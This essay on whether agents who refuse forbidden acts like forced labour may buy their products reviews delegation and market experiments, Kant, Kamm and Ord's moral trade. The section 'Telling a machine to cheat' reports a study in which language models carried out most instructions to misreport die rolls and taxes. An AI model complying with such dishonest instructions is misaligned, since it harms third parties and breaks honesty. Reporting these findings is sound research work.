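A dictator can also pass on a decision for money. In the main game of Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), the dictator has the right to split $10 with a recipient. He can split the money himself or sell that right to an intermediary, at a price he sets and the intermediary cannot refuse. The intermediary starts with $5 and keeps whatever he does not give to the recipient. A fourth player, who loses nothing by the split, can then reduce the dictator's earnings. All 64 participants played each role once.

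A dictator who kept the whole $10 lost an average of $5.22 to punishment. If he instead sold an intermediary the right to divide the money for $10, and the intermediary gave the recipient nothing, he lost $4.30. The recipient was no better off, but the sale reduced the punishment by 18 percent. The reduction was smaller for dictators who made less, and it disappeared for those who made $7.

This reduction is much smaller than the one in Zurich. A likely reason is that Coffman's fourth player could punish only the dictator, whereas the Zurich recipients could punish the deputy instead. If so, a scrupled agent would escape more blame when its supplier is identifiable and has a bad reputation of its own.

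The punishment depended much more on what the dictator earned than on what the recipient got. A dictator who split the $10 equally lost 69 cents, while one who sold the right for $5 to an intermediary who kept everything lost $1.27. Both dictators made $5, but the second one's recipient got nothing. A buyer that earns a modest profit from goods made in terrible conditions might likewise attract little blame.

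Participants made this distinction even when they foresaw what a sale would do. The 46 who expected a sale to make the split less equal also punished sellers less. But participants varied a good deal. Of the 64, 36 punished a direct choice more harshly than a sale at least once, and 18 did the reverse at least once.

Other versions gave weaker results. In one, the dictator could let a third party take money, but doing so did not significantly reduce his punishment. In another, with 24 participants, an intermediary had to take money from the recipient and pass it to the dictator. This clearly reduced the dictator's punishment only when he ended up with the full $10. Coffman suggested that the language of buying and selling may itself soften people's judgement, though he called this speculative. If he is right, a scrupled agent has a reason to present its dealings as purchases even when they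 are not.

According to *Lucas Coffman*, a profile from the economics research centre IGC, people also blame Apple less when it outsources iPod production. That is plausible, but the results of these games may not apply to companies, because a company has a brand, customers and inspectors, while the participants were identified to one another only by letters.

### Middlemen in bribery

The scrupled agent might deal with the unconstrained one through a trader who buys from many mills and sells to many companies. Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2013), in *Intermediaries in corruption*, studied such middlemen in a game that simulated petty bribery between private citizens and public officials. They conclude that intermediaries increase corruption by weakening both sides' scruples about it.

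If the same holds for trade, a middleman would both ease the buyer's conscience and make the seller more willing to do the forbidden act. The buyer would then share in causing any extra wrongs that resulted. A buyer who thought a trader kept him safely removed from the estate that stole the village's timber could be increasing the thefts.

The bribery game left out the useful things middlemen do, such as finding goods or filling in forms. In *Intermediaries increase corruption* (2014), a press release about the experiment, Drugov was cautious about banning middlemen and thought the contribution of honest ones had to be weighed. A trader could also check where timber came from and refuse any that the estate had stolen. The game therefore shows that a middleman can weaken people's scruples, but that is no reason to expect the same of a middleman whose job is to enforce them.

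### Telling a machine to cheat

People can also delegate to software. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing whether this makes them more willing to cheat. In the basic task, a participant rolls a die ten times in private and reports the results. Each roll pays the reported number in cents, so someone who always reports a six can expect to earn about 25 cents more than by reporting honestly.

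Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them. Those using a machine instructed it by writing a rule saying what to report for each roll, choosing a set of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In one study, 597 people were assigned a method at random. In another, with 801 people, those with access to a machine could still report the rolls themselves, and about half did.

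| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | about 95 percent |
| Writing an explicit rule | about 75 percent |
| Choosing examples | about 50 percent |
| Setting a goal on the dial | about 15 percent |

The results were very similar in both studies, so the dishonesty was not simply a reaction to having to use the machine. Exact comparisons between methods are difficult because the options differed. A dial with seven positions, for example, offers several ways to be slightly dishonest. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

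Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to say, even to themselves, exactly what they want done. A company can do something similar by setting its suppliers a price they could meet only with forced labour and leaving them to decide how to meet it. The Sabbath rule on deadlines for hired weavers prevents this kind of vagueness. But honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who had to write the dishonest rule out in full, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation.

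In the next studies, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and 975 others acted as the human agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. A later study taxed earnings, with the tax going to the Red Cross. People asked mach

agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9 percent against 85.0).

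The agents differed much more. Humans carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. In the die task, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the others 98 percent. Adding a warning usually reduced compliance. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness did less. Newer models have replaced all four, so these rates may not describe current ones.

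Human agents who refuse instructions protect potential victims even when the person giving the instructions has no scruples left, but only if that person cannot choose a different agent. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents after seeing some of the agents' past reports, and they preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. The clients in Hamman and colleagues' study could also choose their agents. A buyer that wants the products of forbidden acts will look for sellers that do not refuse, so other sellers' refusals will not restrain it much.

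### Trading at a third party's expense

The best-known experiment on markets and scruples is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could save a laboratory mouse or let it die in return for money. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. When people decided alone, 46 percent took €10 and let the mouse die. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, which they would get only if the mouse died, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. The figure was 76 percent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

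Falk and Szech took this as evidence that markets erode moral values. But their comparison was flawed, because the traders had repeated opportunities to make a deal while the people deciding alone chose only once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the original pattern but attributed it to the repetition, not to trading. An agent that plans to buy every year would still be at risk, because it would face the same temptation repeatedly, whether in a market or not.

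*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, reports a more hopeful result. In their laboratory markets, firms could sell a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that did not. Many buyers paid extra for the harmless product and kept doing so over many rounds, even with more competition among sellers. But people showed less concern for the third party in the market than in similar choices outside it, and participants in China showed less than those in Switzerland. If scruples about purchases vary this much between places and settings, an agent cannot count on its trading partners or its own staff to share them.

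Markets can also hide a buyer's part in a low price. Bartling, Grieder and Zehnder (2017), in *Competitive Pricing Reduces Wasteful Counterproductive Behaviors*, let a powerful buyer choose between two sellers. Sellers punished the buyer significantly less for a low price set by auction than for the same terms dictated by the buyer. A clothing company could therefore get cloth just as cheaply, and with less resentment, by having mills bid against each other instead of naming the price itself. The punishment in this experiment came from the sellers, though, so the result may not extend to forced labourers, who do not take part in the auction.

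### Whether scruples wear away with practice

None of these results shows that delegation changes what people value. Someone may delegate because it benefits him, without changing his mind about treating others unfairly. In the ten-round version of the Zurich game, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second. Recipients did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated, so delegation remained a good way to avoid punishment. Yet neither the deputies nor the dictators who still made the choice themselves became less fair over the ten rounds.

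That counts slightly against Maimonides's fear. But the dictators who kept deciding may have been those with the firmest views, and this version had only 96 participants, 24 of them dictators.

In Coffman's experiment, participants who sold the decision when they were the dictator also punished other sellers less, though the difference was only marginally significant. Selling may have made them more lenient, or they may have been lenient to begin with. If delegating a wrong does cause leniency, a company that buys cloth made with forced labour could gradually stop criticising other companies that do the same, even while keeping forced labour out of its own mills.

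There is also some evidence that people are reluctant to delegate. After both doing and delegating the die or tax task, 74 percent of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. These stated preferences may not predict what people do when delegating saves them money, and the sums in these tasks were too small to test that.

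All these experiments were also brief. A company that buys from the same mill for twenty years will train new managers who have never known any other arrangement, and its profits will depend on the purchases. A proper test of Maimonides's fear would follow such organisations for years to see whether those that had bought the products of forced labour later became more willing to use forced labour themselves.

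## Whether buying defeats the point of the constraint

Suppose that for twenty years a company buys cloth made with forced labour but never wavers in its own refusal to use such labour. If its orders kept as many people in forced labour as its own mills would have, that refusal may have changed only who owned the looms.

This objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A constraint has some point beyond keeping the agent's own hands off the forbidden act.
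2. Buying the products leads to as many forbidden acts as doing them oneself, or more.
3. Keeping a constraint in a way that frustrates its point is not worth the cost.
4. Therefore, an agent that buys gives up what the constraint was for.

Even if the argument works, the company could either stop buying or decide that its constraint is pointless and start using forced labour itself, which would leave no more victims than before. Critics who want the company to stop buying therefore need a reason for keeping the constraint that also counts against the purchase.

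### What a constraint might be for

One common answer is that constraints express the status of the people they protect. Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, sets out Kamm's version, developed from a suggestion of Nozick's, on which a person is more inviolable the fewer the circumstances in which others may harm her without her consent. Inviolability depends on what morality permits, so a murderer who kills five people disregards their inviolability but does not reduce it, and someone who stops him does not increase it. Burri quotes Warren Quinn's explanation of why people should want this status, which is that if others were permitted to injure a person whenever that was best for everyone, his moral standing would be that of a cell in a larger whole.

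If the mill forces more people to weave because of the company's orders, it wrongs them, but they are as inviolable as before, so the orders have not frustrated the point of the constraint. However, the company also has to claim that it may have people enslaved for cheaper cloth as long as somebody else does the enslaving. That permission would make the weavers less inviolable, even if hardly anyone used it. Even a single commission raises this problem, but using leftover cloth from a closed mill does not, because permission to use the cloth doesn't allow anyone to do anything more to the weavers.

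Kamm also thinks there is a reason to reduce the number of violations, because people are feeling creatures who care what happens to them. This reason conflicts with inviolability when someone could save several people only by violating the rights of one. There is no such conflict when a company decides whether to buy cloth, because the company has only its own gain to weigh against the weavers' interests.

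A forced weaver might wonder what good her status does her. Nagel (2008), in *The Value of Inviolability*, discusses rights not to be violated, sacrificed or used, even for valuable ends. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* quotes him as saying that he would accept a significantly higher risk of being murdered rather than lose his right not to be murdered. A weaver could agree with him and still object to the company's narrow rule. She has the right whether or not the company buys, but its money makes a violation more likely. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* makes a similar complaint, that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is not important to potential victims in the right way. A weaver seems to have no more reason to care about the distinction between forcing her to work and paying a mill that does.

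The point of a constraint may also be to protect the agent's own integrity. Gardner discusses a thought of the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who cared whether a wrong came into the world through him, not what people did with it afterwards. On this view, a company could buy the closed mill's cloth with a clear conscience. It could not order new cloth so easily, since its order would help cause the forced labour.

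If integrity means only keeping one's own record clean, the objection's first premise is false, because the constraint then has no further point that buying could defeat. But Kamm argues that concern for one's own record cannot explain constraints. Suppose a man plants a bomb that will kill five people, then repents, but can stop it only by killing a sixth person. Killing the sixth would leave him responsible for fewer deaths, yet most people who accept constraints would forbid it.

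Integrity can also mean that an agent's aims fit together. A company whose growth depends on forced labour has a reason to hope that the mills stay open, even while it says they should close. Buying old cloth once would not put a company in this position, but planning to buy every year to keep up with a rival would.

The third rationale comes from Kant, who held that nobody may treat people merely as means. A buyer of cloth could reply that it has no use for the weavers' captivity and would be just as happy with cloth from free workers at the same price. An ordinary shopper can say this truthfully, but an agent that buys to recover the advantage its rival gets from forced labour cannot, because it needs a price that the mill can offer only by not letting the weavers leave.

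This argument also applies to some extent to buying old cloth, which is cheap for the same reason. But buying old cloth does not cause anyone to be used, and the buyer could answer much of the complaint by paying the weavers what they are owed.

The seller is less likely to have this kind of complaint. Krauss (2019) argues in *Moral Market Design* that paying someone for an act he is morally indifferent to treats him as a mere means no more than paying him to paint a house does. Paying him to do something he thinks is wrong might treat him that way. The mill owner has no scruples for the company's money to overcome, but a foreman who hates the work and needs the job may have some.

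Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks that values rest on the relations between people, and that dividing them into agent-relative and agent-neutral values is not the best way to explain their force. If she is right, the company has to consider what it could say to the weaver. Telling the weaver that its rule concerns only its own conduct would be a weak answer.

Integrity, in the sense of a clean record, is the only one of these rationales under which the buyer may order whatever it likes, provided the order does not count against the record. Under the others, commissioning goods is wrong for various reasons, but a single purchase of goods that already exist is much less objectionable.

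### Whether the scruple spares anyone

A simple version of the weaving example exactly supports the premise that buying leads to as many forbidden acts. The scrupled side again has 60 workers and the rival has 40, and a person forced to weave makes two bolts a day instead of three. Competition among sellers sets the price of a tool at two bolts, so the buyer gets the whole gain from trade.

If the scrupled side refuses to trade, it makes 30 bundles a day. The rival makes 26.7 bundles and forces about 13 people to weave the 26.7 bolts it needs. With trade, the scrupled side makes only tools and buys 40 bolts. It then has 40 bundles and matches the rival in output per worker, but the rival now forces about 33 people to weave 66.7 bolts.

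If the scrupled side had no scruples, the 100 workers would make 66.7 bundles, and about 33 people would weave under force, the same number as with trade. In the earlier version, with three bolts a day, trade raised the number of forced weavers to 25, again the same as if neither side had scruples. This happens however the two sides divide the gain, because free trade moves weaving to wherever cloth is cheapest, which is where the weavers have no choice.

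Basu (2021) develops a game called the Samaritan's Curse to examine what would happen to a group's conduct if its selfish members became moral. In the weaving example, 60 of 100 people could acquire a scruple about forced labour without reducing it at all, as long as they kept buying cloth.

Real trade would not match the example exactly. Transport costs money, the rival may be unable to force so many people to work, and some buyers would pay extra for free-labour cloth, so the scruple would spare some people from forced labour. The effect also depends on the kind of purchase. Buying old stock from a closed mill adds no forced labour, regularly buying finished goods adds some, and commissioning goods can add all the forced labour used to make them.

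So the second premise is nearly true for an agent that buys on a large scale. An occasional buyer can usually reject it, but regains little of what it loses by keeping the constraint.

The third premise, about cost, is the weakest. In the example, trade removes the whole handicap, so the scruple costs the buyer nothing, and it is odd to complain that it is not worth its cost. Someone who holds a constraint absolutely will also deny that it has to be worth anything. But neither reply justifies the purchases. Burri points out that a ban on cheating in an exam does not make it acceptable to skip studying. Likewise, a company that rightly refuses to force anyone to work can still be wrong to pay a mill that does.

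### Buying now to end the practice later

The buyer's best defence is that if it refused to buy, it would lose the power to end forced labour later. That danger is real, since without trade the scrupled side's output per worker is 75 percent of its rival's. If this also slowed its growth to 3 percent a year while the rival grew by 4 percent, it would lose its majority of total output after about 42 years and have only 36 percent after a century. There might then be nobody strong enough to free the weavers.

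This defence accepts more wrongs now to prevent a larger number later, a trade-off that constraints usually rule out. An agent that finds it convincing should explain why it does not use forced labour itself for a few decades and then stop. It can answer that its constraint governs only what it does itself, and that it is free to reason about consequences in everything else. That answer is consistent, but the agent then has to count all the consequences, including several that make buying a poor way to achieve abolition.

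Buying may enrich the supplier. In the two-bolt version the rival gains nothing from the trade, but only because competition holds the price down. In the three-bolt version the rival's output rises from 30 bundles to 35, and it could spend the extra five on guards or weapons.

Buying also gives the scrupled side a selfish reason to put off the abolition of forced labour. In the two-bolt version, a side that buys has 40 bundles a day and would have 30 if forced labour ended, a loss of a quarter of its income. A side that refuses to buy has 30 bundles either way, but abolition would raise its output per worker from 75 percent of the rival's to 100 percent, which gives it a selfish reason to want abolition.

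Its wish to end the practice might also fade in the meantime. The delegation experiments are too short to show whether this happens over decades, but a plan that takes decades to work requires the wish to last that long.

There is little historical support for the defence. Britain's navy helped to end Brazil's slave trade, but buying Brazilian sugar probably did little to pay for the navy, since on Absell's estimates the sugar trade left British and colonial income almost unchanged.

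The defence would be more credible if the agent commissioned nothing, set a date for its last purchase and spent its gains on ending the practice, though each of these conditions is harder to meet than it looks.

An agent that avoided both commissions and the regular visits that amount to them could buy only stock that would exist anyway, and there is not much of it. In the example, the scrupled side needs 40 new bolts every day to keep level with its rival, and the rival can supply them only by forcing about 20 more people to weave. An agent that strictly follows this condition will therefore recover only a little of its lost influence.

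An agent can easily announce a date when it will stop buying and then postpone it, since it will probably depend on the supplier most when the date arrives. The American exception for forced-labour goods in short supply had no end date and lasted more than 85 years. An agent could make its promise to stop more believable by giving someone else a large deposit to keep if it went on buying.

Spending the gains on abolition may achieve less than it seems to. Each day of trade gives the scrupled side 10 extra bundles and adds 40 bolts of forced weaving. The rival would give up forced labour for a day in return for 6.7 bundles, the difference between the 26.7 it makes with forced labour and the 20 it could make without. Ten bundles therefore buy a day and a half without forced labour, which prevents 1.5 × 26.7 = 40 bolts. An agent that spent its whole gain this way would only cancel the forced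 labour its own purchases had caused, and would have nothing left to strengthen its position.

To do better, the agent would need a way to end the practice permanently for less money than paying for every day. A binding treaty with the rival might do this, or a machine that made weavers unnecessary. The agent could also invest the gains and act once they had grown, but the people it freed later would not be the people who had woven its cloth. Nozick objected to sacrificing some people for others because no larger person enjoys the benefit. An agent that accepts constraints for this reason would find it hard to justify leaving today's weavers unfree so that their grandchildren can be free.

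### Paying others to stop

A scrupled agent can also pay its rival to give up the forbidden act. Ord (2015) describes such exchanges in *Moral Trade*. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. Paul does not think animals matter morally, but he cares a great deal about poverty, so both think the bargain makes the world better. Victoria could also pay someone directly to stop eating meat, which Ord calls a mixed moral trade because one side gains morally and the other gains money.

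Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. By that definition, buying cloth from the rival is also a moral trade. The two sides in the weaving example have equally good workers, and they have a reason to trade only because one of them will not use force. Ord even mentions that someone might think it wrong to tell a lie himself to prevent suffering, but not wrong to persuade another person to tell it.

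Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, proposes a narrower test that separates the two transactions. An exchange counts as a moral trade only if each party cares about the other's beliefs and the conduct that follows from them. If a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that both can keep their holy days, the swap does not count, because neither is trying to change what the other does. An agent that buys cloth and cares only about keeping its own rule is like these colleagues, whereas an agent that pays the rival to stop is trying to change what the rival does.

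Paying others to stop is compatible with almost any constraint, since the payer neither does nor asks for anything forbidden. A person who keeps a constraint may think that what others do matters less than what he does, but Ord doubts that such a person can think it does not matter at all. Someone who refuses to eat meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer presumably cares to some extent whether they suffer. This supports the claim that constraints have a point beyond the agent's own conduct.

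The table compares the three policies in the two-bolt version. "Just enough" means 6.7 bundles a day, the amount that leaves the rival as well off without forced labour as with it.

| Policy of the scrupled side | Its bundles | Rival's bundles | Its output per worker, relative to the rival's | Bolts made by forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to buy | 30 | 26.7 | 75 percent | 26.7 |
| Buying | 40 | 26.7 | 100 percent | 66.7 |
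| Paying just enough to stop | 23.3 | 26.7 | about 58 percent | 0 |

An agent that mainly wants to keep up with its rival should buy, and one that mainly wants to reduce the weavers' forced labour should pay. Refusing is second best for both goals, but it is the only one of the three policies that needs no agreement with the rival, which is an advantage if the rival can't be trusted.

The scrupled side pays half a bundle a day for each person freed, about as much as a free worker makes. The burden depends on the sizes of the two sides. If the scrupled side had 90 of the 100 workers, it would pay only 1.7 bundles out of 45, and its output per worker would be about 72 percent of the rival's, compared with 75 percent if it refused to trade. A large majority could therefore end forced labour at little cost, but a side with only a small lead would weaken itself further against a rival it already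 struggles to match.

The price also rises with the profit from the forbidden act. In the three-bolt version, the rival makes 30 bundles with forced labour and 20 without, so it would want 10 bundles to stop. If it also sold cloth to the scrupled side, it would have 35 bundles and might hold out for 15. The scrupled side could try to lower the price by threatening to stop buying, but the rival would have little reason to believe a customer that depended on its cloth.

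Governments and charities pay people to stop. In 1987, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon, and Pelc counts more than 140 such swaps since. Norway pays into a fund that compensates Brazilian farmers for not clearing the forest. The £20 million Britain paid slave-owners was also partly a payment to stop, although Parliament did not let them refuse it.

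That payment went to the owners, which shows what can be objectionable about paying someone to stop. Krauss would allow such payments only to stop legal acts, because nobody has a right to break the law, and so nobody can sell one. On this view, a mill owner in a country that bans forced labour has nothing to sell, and the right response is to call the police. Between rival states there may be no police to call, and paying may then be better than leaving people in captivity, though it does not compensate the weavers for the years they have lost.

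Payment also requires trust. Ord distinguishes factual trust, that the other party will do what it promised, from counterfactual trust, that it would not have done the same without the payment. Inspections and deposits can help with factual trust, but they cannot show whether a mill that accepts money to free its weavers was already about to replace them with machines. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on how groups with different values might share the long-run future, suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. This would largely solve the problem of factual trust, but even a perfect contract would not reveal what the other party would have done without one.

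Some people dislike the idea in itself. In two survey experiments on about 4,300 Americans in total before the 2024 election, Pelc found large majorities open to moral trades over party politics and abortion. Their main worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort with putting a price on beliefs. People who judged by consequences were significantly more willing to trade than those who reasoned from duties. If this holds more widely, the agents most likely to keep constraints are among the least likely to pay others to observe them. But the surveys covered hypothetical bargains between citizens, and people may feel differently about freeing someone from a mill.

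A common worry is that such payments drive out moral motives. Krauss replies that an unconstrained agent has no moral motives bearing on the act to drive out. Ord is more hopeful and cites Aristotle's view that people become just by acting justly, even if they do so at first for the wrong reasons. A rival that ran its mills with free workers for twenty years might come to find forced labour repugnant, or it might return to forced labour on the day the payments ended.

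### Payments that invite threats

If an agent is known to pay others to stop a forbidden practice, someone may start it in order to be paid. Ord considers a man who takes up eating meat in the hope that vegetarians will pay him to give it up. Krauss imagines a man who threatens to buy hundreds of pounds of meat and throw it away. He also describes a real case from 2005, in which the owner of a rabbit called Toby put up a website threatening to eat the rabbit unless people sent $50,000.

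Ord does not expect such incentives to make moral trade harmful overall, because people who believed that their offers made things worse would stop making them. This is too optimistic if there are many payers. Each payment may free some weavers while encouraging threats against everyone else who cares about weavers, and a payer that ignores this harm will keep paying. Stopping is also hard when real people will suffer for it.

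The post *extortion and trade negotiations* distinguishes threats from ordinary bargains by comparing each outcome with the default, meaning what would happen if nobody made a demand. In extortion, giving in leaves the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat would leave both parties worse off than the default.

Suppose the rival in the two-bolt version demands more money and threatens to double the number of its forced weavers from about 13 to 27. If it did so and nobody bought its cloth, it would have too few toolmakers and more cloth than it could use, and its output would fall from 26.7 bundles to 13.3. Its only reason to do this would be to frighten the scrupled side, so the demand is extortion. A demand for 6.7 bundles to give up the original 13 weavers is not extortion, because the rival would go on using them if nobody paid.

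The scrupled side could remove the incentive to start new practices by paying only for those that existed before it made any offer, and only on the scale they had then. But this would reward those who had done the most wrong by the chosen date, and in most real cases outsiders would find it hard to tell what the default had been. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade have the same payoff structure but differ in other respects, such as what a player's response signals to others who may make threats later.

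Within a country, courts can provide some protection. Krauss cites the doctrine of abuse of right, under which owners may not use their property simply to harm others or to extract payment for stopping. Courts have applied similar reasoning to fences built only to spite neighbours. Rivals that recognise no common court cannot rely on such protection, and Forethought is not sure that a legal system which reliably prevented threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone.

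Forethought also warns that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Unwillingness to threaten would then be another scruple that reduces the influence of those who hold it. In Christiano's extreme example, a group with 1 percent of the world's power threatens to destroy the world unless it receives half, a strategy the other 99 percent cannot copy.

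Buying makes such threats easier to carry out. The rival that threatened to double its forced weavers would lose half its output if it had no customers for the extra cloth. But if the scrupled side buys cloth at two bolts for a tool, the rival can sell whatever it does not need and still have 26.7 bundles. It would then lose nothing by carrying out the threat, and the scrupled side could no longer tell the threat from ordinary business.
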